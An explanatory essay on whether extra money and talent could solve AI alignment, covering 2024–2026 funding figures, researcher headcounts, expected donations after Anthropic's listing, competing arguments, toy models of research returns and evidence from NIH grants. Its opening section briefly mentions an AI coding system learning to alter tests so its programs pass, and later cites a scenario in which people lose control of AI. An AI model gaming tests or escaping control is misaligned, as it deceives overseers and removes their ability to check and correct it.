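# Whether more money and talent could buy solutions to AI alignment

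## What is being spent, on whom, and what a solution would mean

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The problem exists because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They expose a large network to vast amounts of text, then reward the outputs that human or automated graders prefer, which reinforces whatever habits earn the reward. Those habits usually resemble what the developers wanted, but not always. A coding system rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to alter the tests. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes the larger worry that future systems could pursue goals nobody gave them, at people's expense.

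Researchers and funders disagree about what holds alignment work back. Some say the field mainly lacks money. Others say it lacks ideas, judgement about which ideas to pursue, or people and organisations able to use more money well. The dispute now matters in practice because money is arriving quickly. How much the field has achieved, or how far it is from solving alignment, does not determine whether it has good uses for more funding.

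### Three things money might buy

People who want alignment "solved" can have quite different purchases in mind.

The most modest kind of solution is a fix for a known failure. Testers find that a chatbot flatters its users, or gives dangerous instructions when someone presents the request as fiction. Engineers retrain it, and the failure becomes rarer. Money plainly buys this, and AI companies pay for much of it because customers want it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a personal overview of the field, reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their intended behaviour.

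Fixes can accumulate while the risk of serious harm rises, so lowering risk is a separate goal. The same overview judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes of more capable systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer halves the rate at which its AI agents do something badly wrong, while customers start giving those agents jobs on which an error does three times the damage. Expected harm then rises by half. Money can also lower risk without making any model better aligned, by paying for tests of what a model can do, monitoring that catches misbehaviour early, or "control", methods for getting useful work safely out of an untrusted model.

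The most demanding thing money could buy is a method that people can trust for systems more capable than themselves. People can usually fix a method only after they notice it has failed. When overseers cannot check a system's work, a lack of known failures is no longer good evidence that the method works, and if the first serious failure is irreversible, it will be too late to learn from it. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a search for technical projects ambitious enough that they might still work on systems far beyond human ability.

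People disagree about how many researchers are trying to align superintelligence. In June 2026 two people who work in AI safety published *PSA*, a short post saying that almost nobody works on the problem directly. The exceptions they could name were the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit pursuing a research bet by Paul Christiano), probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. They wrote that most of their other colleagues help indirectly. A commenter objected that a few hundred people do incremental work on supervision, honesty and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and that this work is likely to stay useful as systems grow stronger. Another commenter pointed out that a method might only have to work for the earliest superhuman systems, if those systems then had time to help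 people align their successors.

Money spent on ordinary engineering pays for fixes to today's models. It also pays for part of a trustworthy method, but only if the lessons from those models carry over to later ones.

### The terms of the dispute

The marginal return on funding is what one more dollar or researcher adds, as distinct from what all spending so far has achieved. Suppose testers have spent $100 million and found 20 serious flaws in a family of models, an average of one per $5 million. A funder can't tell from that average what another $5 million would achieve, because the testers might find nothing if the easy flaws are gone, or five more flaws if they now have good tools.

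Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can spend well in a given period, given its managers, mentors, founders and grantmakers (the people who find, investigate and approve projects for a funder). A team whose one senior researcher can supervise four newcomers gains little this year from a grant to hire twenty. If the team had three years to train more supervisors, the same grant might be excellent. Peter Favaloro, writing as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said that his organisation had too little capacity to make technical grants, and that when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

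A field faces a conceptual bottleneck when progress requires a new way of framing the problem and more work within existing framings adds little. Before 1915, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newtonian gravity could not explain. Better telescopes would have measured the drift more precisely without explaining it. Einstein explained it with a theory he had begun in 1907 from the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. Commenters under *PSA* argued over whether alignment resembles that case or the first nuclear piles, whose builders had to measure quantities they could not calculate from first principles. Money for experiments does much more good in the nuclear case.

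Research taste is skill at choosing problems and approaches that turn out to matter, before the results are in. Suppose two researchers in 2016 are equally diligent and earn the same salary. One studies how people might supervise very large trained networks, and the other builds a theory for a kind of AI that nobody goes on to build. A funder can easily pay both, but it is hard to tell in 2016 whose work will matter, and it is not obvious that a bigger budget makes this easier.

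Members of a preparadigmatic field do not yet agree on its central problems, methods or standards of success. In the quarrel under *PSA*, for example, participants could not agree on whether research into debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, counts as alignment work at all. A funder in a settled science can ask experts to rank proposals and expect them to share some idea of what a good result looks like, but in alignment the ranking depends heavily on which experts the funder asks.

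### The money

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. For comparison, an estimate made at the time put the entire field's 2017 spending at about $9 million.

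Some of these commitments cover two or three years, so grantees will not have spent $1 billion by December. The portfolio also includes security work and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and connecting people), so the amount for alignment research itself is smaller than the headline figure.

The other funders are much smaller, and several of their 2026 figures are outside estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
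|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | its own statement |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million | estimate: growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250 million | estimate, from a plan to give $1 billion across all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30 million | $100 million | its own stated plan |
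| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | $20–40 million | its own stated plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | about $20 million | estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | none | about $20 million | estimate |
| Manifund | about $6 million | about $6 million | estimate: first half of the year, doubled |

The rows in the table add up to roughly half a billion dollars for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders also give through one another, and they include some spending that has little to do with alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for instance, also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The table omits government funding, such as the UK's Alignment Project, and whatever universities and AI companies spend on their own staff.

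These sums are small next to the AI companies' capital spending. Anthropic alone has committed tens of billions of dollars to secure advanced Nvidia chips, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The companies do not publish comparable safety budgets, so outsiders have had to estimate them from headcount. One estimate multiplied guessed sizes for the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture by median salaries, then doubled the result to cover overheads. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is no guide to 2026, because it assumed Anthropic had 164 employees and because doubling salaries probably falls well short of covering the computing costs of research on frontier models.

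### The people

For the most recent detailed headcount, in September 2025, the compiler listed every AI safety organisation that turned up through web searches and an AI research tool. The compiler then looked at each one's website, staff profiles and published work, and made an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). The guesses total about 600 for technical safety and 500 for governance, policy and advocacy, compared with about 400 overall in the compiler's 2022 estimate.

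Readers found that the count included some people it shouldn't have and missed others. It listed one organisation twice and included all the staff of some policy centres, although only a fraction of them work on advanced AI. The omissions were probably larger. The compiler searched for organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety, which leaves out many academics, several Chinese institutes and people inside companies who do safety work under another name. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at major companies and universities.

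Counts of safety staff at AI companies depend heavily on the definition used. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe among the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with around 200 of them at OpenAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The September 2025 headcount put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15. Most of that gap probably comes from a looser definition of a safety worker, since six months of hiring could hardly account for it. Neither number is a count of alignment researchers in the narrow sense, of whom a commenter guessed there are "a few hundred".

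Growth rates may be more useful than totals for judging what extra money adds. A curve fitted to the headcount shows technical staff growing 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the compiler assigned each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding, which leaves out all growth within organisations. But even twice that rate would be far below the growth in Coefficient Giving's commitments, which doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. Unless hiring has sped up enormously since the last count, funding per researcher is rising steeply. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for top talent, so extra money may equip or retain people already in the field without adding anyone new.

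New people are available. Research fellowships in AI safety may graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, on one projection, about double the number of people counted in the whole field a year earlier. The field's absorptive capacity depends on how many of them existing organisations can employ and supervise, and on how many people there are to give the money away. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world do that job.

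### The expected wave of donations

Funders expect far more money because many founders and employees of AI companies have said they intend to give away a large part of their shares, which they can sell more easily once the company is listed on a stock market. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the stock closed its first day at $97.17, Mint reported. The $81.3 billion it raised broke a record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

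Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Little of this money can be given away immediately, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

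OpenAI has not gone public. In September 2026 it ruled out an IPO that year (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By November its president, Greg Brockman, said it would be ready in 2027, but he did not commit to a date (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, 2026).

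The often-cited figure of $40 billion a year comes from Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. It is a modelled projection of what AI wealth could add to American philanthropy across all causes if both companies list, as *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) explains. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure of at least $37 billion a year, also for philanthropy in general. The charities now courting Anthropic's staff include many in global health and animal welfare. Still, if a twentieth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

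There are reasons to discount the projection. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, said in the same story that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Stan raised a different concern, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. A fall in AI stocks would shrink the budgets of the people who check the companies' work, even if the systems were no less dangerous.

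Coefficient Giving cites the possible wave as one reason to spend faster now. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years. This argument about how much money organisations can absorb assumes that those built quickly in 2026 will be the ones worth funding in 2028.

### No second field to compare with

Between 2024 and 2026, the annual commitments of alignment's largest funder rose about sixfold, and over roughly the same period AI models became better aligned on several measures. The funding may not have caused the improvement, because AI companies also earned far more revenue in those years, had stronger models to work with, and had their own commercial reasons to stop their products from misbehaving. Measuring what the philanthropic money contributed would require observing the same field in the same years without it.

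Medical researchers test whether a treatment works by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others at random. There is only one alignment field to study, and its funders do not choose projects at random. They back projects they expect to do well, so funded projects would tend to look better than rejected ones even if the grants had made no difference. Studying a single grant does not show what difference the money made either, because a good researcher rejected by one funder may find another or do similar work at a company.

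The outcome is also hard to observe. The next round of tests can show whether a fix worked, but the only evidence of lower risk, if any, is the absence of accidents. Nobody can fully test a method that works on systems more capable than people until such systems exist, and by then the decision about how much to spend on finding it will already have been made.

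## The arguments, and a model of what extra money adds

There is no second alignment field to compare with, so arguments about funding rest mostly on how few researchers there are and what kind of work the problem seems to require. People who focus on the number of researchers usually conclude that the field is underfunded, while those who focus on the kind of work often conclude that more money would fund more of the wrong research. Both arguments leave out how output would respond to a larger budget, which simple arithmetic can help estimate.

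### The case that the field is underfunded

In the most prominent call for more money, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, and wanted safety spending to be comparable with spending on making AI more capable. The paper's 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

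The same paper concedes much to people who think the shortage is of ideas. It says that bigger computers alone would not solve the problems on its list, that "leaps of progress may be needed", and that it is unknown whether technical work could succeed in time. It argues for spending because researchers have done comparatively little on many of these problems, so more work may help. It also calls for work that does not need a breakthrough, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse. A third of the budget could therefore do a lot of good even if nobody found a trustworthy way to align superhuman systems.

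Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argues that too few people work on alignment. Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, 30,000 of whom had attended a single conference. He counted roughly seven people on OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, in a company of about 400. He wanted billion-dollar projects modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. He said the existing effort was, at best, like giving a few grants to random laboratories doing basic vaccine science.

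Aschenbrenner also argued that the field's lack of progress is close to zero evidence that alignment is intractable, because an effort of that size and quality could not have built GPT-4 either. An example with invented numbers shows why he has a point. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that well-funded research can solve alignment. If it can, a field this small might have had a 5% chance of succeeding already. Learning that the field has failed should then lower that person's confidence from 50% to about 49%. But such a thin record also can't show that money would solve the problem.

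The ratio of 300 to one is weaker evidence, because few people work on perpetual motion either, and adding more would not help. Aschenbrenner expects good returns mainly because he thinks alignment is a machine-learning problem on which researchers can now run experiments, where they once had only thought experiments. He also reported that OpenAI would gladly have hired more alignment researchers, but that there were few great ones to hire, so his essay is hard to read as a plea for money alone. He hoped to fill the gap by drawing excellent machine-learning researchers into the field, which works only if their skill carries over to alignment.

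### The case that money cannot buy the missing ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on alignment since about 2001, doubts that more money would help much. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that a billion dollars put into the field would produce "mostly noise". He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could use its simple, robust ideas to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he thinks people can't write that textbook by trial and error, because the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful system would kill the people who needed to learn from it.

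Yudkowsky's example of a simple, robust idea comes from machine learning. Each unit in a neural network applies a small function to its input and passes on the result. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that makes networks with many layers hard to train. The ReLU, which replaced it and worked much better, outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Yudkowsky sees this as a warning that a whole field can miss something simple for decades. Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the same function, that machine learning advances when people try crude fixes and see what works. Both readings fit the history. But anyone who tried a ReLU could measure the improvement, and Yudkowsky thinks researchers won't be able to do that with the AI systems that matter most, at least not in time to use the results.

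For the same reason, Yudkowsky expects little from paying recognised geniuses $5 million each to change fields. They earned their reputations in fields where people can check results quickly, and may do much worse where people cannot. They probably would not know where the real difficulties lie or be able to tell good alignment work from bad, and neither would the funders. He concedes that very able people, especially those still in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, are more likely than most to contribute. In his sketch of a world that survives, half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. So he thinks a large supply of talent would help, but doubts that anyone can buy it on demand.

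Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment and tried to mentor others, does not think it feasible to point people at the parts of the problem that matter. He wrote this in a comment under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a post about academics wondering what to do as AI takes over their work. He said newcomers don't seem inclined to live with an unresolved question for years, or to keep overhauling the concepts they started with. He offered several possible explanations, including overconfidence and lack of intelligence, but settled on none. He also guessed that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution, though he allowed that he might be deluded. Aschenbrenner could accept that guess and still call for billions, since he thinks the past effort was tiny.

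John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, puts more of the blame on incentives. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has fooled the sensors. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems, produces small but tangible results, and feels he is making progress. He stays, and funders keep paying him. After enough rounds of this, most people left in the field are working on whatever was easy. Wentworth thinks that people with roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc see ways to approach the hard problems, but that the student clubs feeding the field have mostly recruited people below that level.

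Readers who reviewed the essay a year later disagreed about it. One thought much of what Wentworth complains about is correct prioritisation, because people should work where they can make progress. This reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of trainees at MATS, a research mentoring programme. The review cited a remark by the researcher Leo Gao that bad incentives lead to mostly poor work in many fields, but a few people do good work anyway. If alignment is like those fields, waste is a normal part of research and not a special reason to avoid funding it.

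Yudkowsky's claim that the field is making no real progress also looks too strong for today's models, since *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes gains on several alignment measures. He would probably reply that those measures do not cover systems able to kill everyone.

### When researchers duplicate one another's work

Economists often model research output as the number of researchers raised to some power below one. Each newcomer adds less than the last because people unknowingly repeat one another's experiments and tend to take the most promising projects first. With a power of one half, output grows as the square root of staff, so expanding from the roughly 600 technical researchers in the September 2025 headcount to 6,000 would multiply output by √10, or about 3.2. Each researcher would then produce about a third as much on average, and each result would cost about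 three times as much.

The power of one half is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of how AI might speed up technological progress, uses three-quarters, so ten times the staff produces 5.6 times the output. It also includes a second penalty, for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. With the study's values, keeping progress at the same percentage rate would take about nine times as many researchers once the level of technology has doubled. Under another rule mentioned in the study, the second penalty disappears, but progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

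*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling that compute raises learning by half of (√2 − 1), or about a fifth. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), works out the extreme case, in which a company raises safety's share of its compute from 5% to 100%. The company then uses twenty times as much safety compute and learns 2.74 times as fast.

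| Assumed rule | Output from twice the input | Output from ten times the input |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of staff | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Staff to the power of three-quarters | 1.68 | 5.62 |
| Logarithm of staff, starting from 600 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Gan's rule for safety compute | 1.21 | 2.08 |

These rules allow a rough estimate of what the one-third that Bengio and colleagues demand would achieve. Gan cites an Anthropic figure that safety used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. Raising that share to a third would be a 5.6-fold increase, and output would rise to 2.4 times its present level under the square-root rule, 3.6 times under the three-quarters rule, and 1.7 times under Gan's rule. The estimate relies on one week at one company, and the proposal covers much besides alignment, but the gain is well short of fivefold under all three rules.

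Whether such a gain is worth its price depends on how much the present work is worth. Suppose the field costs C a year and produces results worth V. Under the square root, hiring ten times as many people adds 2.16V in value and costs another 9C, so it pays if V is more than about 4.2 times C. The threshold is about twice C under the power of three-quarters and 25 times C under the logarithm. The funders' expected total for 2026 was about $1.8 billion, so even under the logarithm, the expansion pays if the work is worth more than about $45 billion. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of a $100 trillion loss would be worth $100 billion.

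Someone who believes that current research reduces the risk of catastrophe even slightly should therefore want a much larger field, whichever rule is right. Yudkowsky thinks V is close to zero, so multiplying it would add almost nothing. The exponent matters much less to this dispute than whether current research does any good.

Gan's scenario also shows how a modest gain in learning might produce a large gain in safety. It covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts, with a 75% chance that people lose control. Each unit of safety knowledge reduces the remaining danger by the same proportion, so the benefits compound. On Gan's numbers, doubling safety compute throughout would make the danger in the final month about 27% lower. Shifting even more compute from customers to safety, concentrated early, would cut the overall chance of catastrophe from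 75% to 51%.

Those percentages follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%. He acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. In the main version, safety knowledge also builds up steadily and stays just as useful in stronger systems. People who think the field lacks the right ideas would reject these assumptions, so the scenario cannot be evidence against their view.

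### When money waits for research leads

Money and research leads (people who can choose a direction and supervise others) may be complementary inputs, each worth little without the other. Let M stand for money and L for leads, with both starting at 1, and suppose that

output = 1 / (0.5/M + 0.5/L).

Output starts at 1/(0.5 + 0.5), or 1. Doubling the money raises it to 1/(0.25 + 0.5), or 1.33, and ten times the money raises it to 1.82. As the money grows without limit, 0.5/M approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, so output stays below 2 on any budget if the number of leads is fixed. Doubling both the money and the leads raises output to 2.

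Under this formula, the best use of the next dollar changes as a field gets richer. A small increase in L adds (M/L)² times as much output as an equal increase in M. The two add the same amount when M and L are equal, but once M has doubled, the increase in L adds four times as much. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If money and leads were in balance in 2024 and the number of leads had not changed since, output would now be 1.71. Doubling the money from there would raise output to 1.85, while doubling the leads instead would raise it to 3.

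The number of leads has presumably grown since 2024, and nobody has measured the balance, so these figures show only the direction of the change. They show how the claim that the field is short of money could have been true in 2023 and false in 2026. Aschenbrenner reported that OpenAI could not find enough great alignment researchers, which suggests that leads were already scarce at one well-funded employer when he wrote.

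Money can also produce leads, though slowly. Suppose a unit of new money is split evenly between running projects and training leads, and this raises both M and L to 1.5. Output is then 1.5, compared with 1.33 if all the money goes to projects. But Wentworth tried to train people for the hard problems and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Funders should therefore treat the number of leads as nearly fixed if they need results next year, but not if they can wait ten years.

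### Searching for rare people

Perhaps only a very few people can supply the missing ideas. Suppose one recruit in 1,000 can do the conceptual work and nobody can tell in advance which one. The chance that none of 100 recruits can do it is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance that at least one can. That chance rises to 63% with 1,000 recruits and 95% with 3,000.

This treats alignment as a best-shot problem, where the outcome depends on the single best attempt. If the outcome depends instead on the worst-defended point, one brilliant recruit will not be enough.

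If these odds are right, the scarcity of talent is a reason to spend more. A field of 600 researchers would have a 45% chance of containing at least one suitable person, so its failure to find the right ideas would not be surprising. The 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows projected for 2026 would have an 86% to 92% chance of including one. The expected number of suitable people rises in proportion to the number recruited, unlike output in the duplication model.

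The answer depends heavily on the figure of one in 1,000, which is invented. At that rate, if supporting a recruit for a trial year costs $200,000, finding one suitable person costs $200 million on average. At one in 100,000 the average cost is $20 billion, and 2,500 fellows would have only a 2.5% chance of including anybody suitable. At one in a million it is $200 billion, roughly the cost of the Apollo programme in current money according to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*. That post calls such a sum expensive but affordable if building superintelligence safely required it. Finding a million plausible recruits would be harder than finding the money. The scarcity of talent is a reason to spend at one in 1,000, but it becomes a reason not to at some point before one in a million.

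The odds also depend on who is recruited. Scouts who know where to look could do much better than average, and if Wentworth is right about physics postdocs, those are an obvious place to start. Another commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* suggested that the average falls as the field grows, because the people with the best strategic judgement saw the problem coming and joined before AI was fashionable. If so, the next 1,000 recruits offer worse odds than the last 1,000.

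The shortage of ideas is therefore a good argument against spending only if suitable people are so rare that no affordable search would find one, funders would find such people but fail to recognise them, or the work needs more time than anyone has. Yudkowsky makes all three claims, but arguments about rarity support only the first.

### Recognising good conceptual work

A funder who thinks talent is rare can answer the pessimists by paying for a bigger search. The pessimists respond that people who cannot judge the work cannot run the search. If funders recognized and backed only one in ten suitable people, 1,000 recruits would give the same 9.5% chance of success as 100 recruits would if funders recognized every suitable person.

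However, recognition doesn't have to be very good to be useful. A screening test might catch 90% of suitable people and wrongly pass 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 recruits, only one of them suitable, it would probably pass the suitable person along with about 50 others. Supporting all of them at $200,000 each would cost about $10 million a year, which a field with a billion-dollar budget could easily afford.

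Recruiting more people helps little if the test for renewing their funding favours the wrong ones, as in Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob. Suppose ten of the 1,000 recruits are suited to the hard problems and work on them, and each has a 10% chance of producing something visible in any year. The other 990 work on easier problems, and each has a 60% chance. The funder renews only those with something to show. After three annual renewals, about 214 of the others remain, and the expected number of suitable people is 0.01. Recruiting ten times as many people would leave about 2,140 of the others and, very probably, none of the suitable people.

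Money could fix this failure. Keeping all 1,000 people for three years, whatever they produced, would cost $600 million. But the funder would have to be patient and know roughly what to ask for. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wrote that the most important problems tend to be "illegible", or hard to state in a way outsiders can assess, so people who work on them are less likely to get grants, mentors or collaborators. He added that nobody has a list of the real problems to give newcomers. If he is right, a funder could not write a useful call for proposals.

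Experts are a less reliable guide here than in a settled science. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* points out that alignment research can fail by being too concrete to apply to advanced AI in time, or too abstract to ever connect with real systems. Some people judge a project too concrete while others judge the same project too abstract, depending on how they think AI will become dangerous. In the discussion under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment of Yudkowsky's list four years later, readers still disagreed about whether anyone knows how to make an AI care about things in the world rather than the signals it receives. Forecasting records might help a funder choose whom to trust, but the readers also disagreed about how much better the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's record was than Yudkowsky's.

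Funders could avoid having to predict who will succeed by paying after the work is done. Yudkowsky thought they would do a little better than by simply paying recognised geniuses if they credibly promised large rewards to anyone who produces good work, and kept those rewards separate from advance payments to people who might produce some later. Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product that meets a set standard if anyone makes it. Aschenbrenner mentioned billion-dollar prizes in a footnote. These writers disagree about nearly everything else here, but all see some use for prizes. With a prize, somebody still has to judge whether the work has succeeded, and conclusive evidence that a method works on systems more capable than people may come too late to award anything.

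Judges can recognise failure more easily than success. Benson-Tilsen recommends that beginners play a game in which one person proposes a design for a safe AI and another looks for the reason it cannot work. A good counterexample is often short, and people who disagree about what to build can still agree that it shows a design won't work. A funder could pay for such refutations without being able to judge which idea will succeed. That would remove bad proposals and make good ones easier to find, although a proposal may remain unrefuted only because nobody capable has tried to refute it.

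An AI company also has to recognize sound work when it decides which alignment method to use. A philanthropist who can't tell which researchers to fund can fund them all, but the company can't use every method they produce. Suppose one of 100 proposed methods is sound, and the company has time to examine 20 chosen at random. It has a 20% chance of examining the sound one. If new grants add 200 unsound methods, that chance falls below 7%. In this case extra money does harm, as Yudkowsky predicts when he writes that noise would drown out what little progress there is. If some of the money pays for examining 60 methods instead of 20, the chance returns to 20%.

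### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even a funder with perfect judgement might run out of time. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, separates alignment work that many people can do at once from work that has to happen one step after another. His toy model has 900 researcher-years of parallel work and 25 years of sequential work. Ninety researchers would finish the parallel work in ten years and 900 would finish it in one, but the sequential work would still take 25. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, a project that finishes all the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years for the sequential work, which is one year too few.

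His clearest example of parallel work is many people studying how the first artificial mind thinks, once they have tools that show some of its workings. His clearest example of sequential work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds at all. He compares this with Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to spend years reworking the basic ideas. Sometimes, he adds, a new generation has to be trained on a slightly wrong theory before there is anyone who understands it well enough, and is young enough, to replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years of lavish funding will not be enough. Much present research lies between the two kinds, and the closer it is to observing how current models behave, the more easily people can divide it among themselves.

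A growing field is likely to do the most easily divided work first, leaving tasks on which extra researchers help less and less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises this possibility for a fast-growing population of AI researchers. The exponent in the duplication model would then fall as staff numbers rose, so good returns on the first few thousand researchers would not show that the next few thousand would add as much.

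Soares treats the length of the sequential part as fixed. That makes sense if the delay comes from the time people need to learn a subject and rethink it, but less sense if the field is waiting for someone to have a lucky idea. Suppose progress needs three new ways of framing the problem, one after another, and a single team has the same chance of finding the next one at any time. If each takes that team eight years on average, all three take 24. Four independent teams that all move on as soon as one succeeds would average two years for each, or six in total. Money can pay for the three extra teams, but they save no time if all four think alike, or if three of them can't tell that the fourth has succeeded.

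Slowing down AI development is another way to get more time. In Gan's scenario, a company that halves the share of its compute going to capability research reaches the final level of AI after 22.1 months instead of 18. The four extra months would help a team that has experiments to finish, but would do little for a field that needs a new generation of theorists.

People who think alignment needs decades therefore tend to favor other approaches. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, which answers a later and longer piece by Aschenbrenner, predicts that technical alignment will not succeed in the time that AI progress probably leaves. It says some people should still try, because nobody can rule out a string of breakthroughs. Benson-Tilsen thinks that stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important than alignment research, and that raising human intelligence would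 be a better investment, though both would also cost money.

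## What more money did in other sciences

The exponents and odds in these models are assumptions, because nobody has the data to estimate them for alignment. Economists have better data on other sciences, especially American biomedicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, keeps records of both accepted and rejected applications, so researchers can compare similar scientists or research areas that got different amounts of money partly by luck.

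### One more grant for one more scientist

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, compared scientists whose applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000 scored just above or just below the funding line. The two groups were probably about equally good, but only the first got the money. They found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years. That was a 7% increase, so a typical applicant would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

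Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because funding is competitive, which gives good applicants other places to look for money. Suppose a laboratory is refused a $1.7 million grant but raises $1.4 million elsewhere. Comparing it with a laboratory that won the grant shows only what the extra $300,000 does, so the result doesn't mean that a paper costs $1.7 million. If the NIH had funded the first laboratory, the $1.4 million would have paid for somebody else's research. NIH money may therefore add much more to science as a whole than to the output of the scientist who receives it.

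The comparison also depends on how strictly the funder follows its scores. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH training programme for young scientists, points out that many agencies let staff depart from the reviewers' ranking. If staff fund applicants below the line because they look promising, the winners and losers near the line are no longer alike. The study concludes that comparisons at a cutoff do not suit many funding systems. It also found that reviewers' recommendations predicted later success in independent research better than staff's choices. Alignment funders can't simply leave decisions to reviewers, though, because reviewers in alignment disagree about what good work is.

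Other estimates don't settle how much grants affect productivity. Saygitov (2014), in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, noted that earlier studies had reached quite different results. Saygitov's own data came from a Russian grant competition in medicine with only 46 winners.

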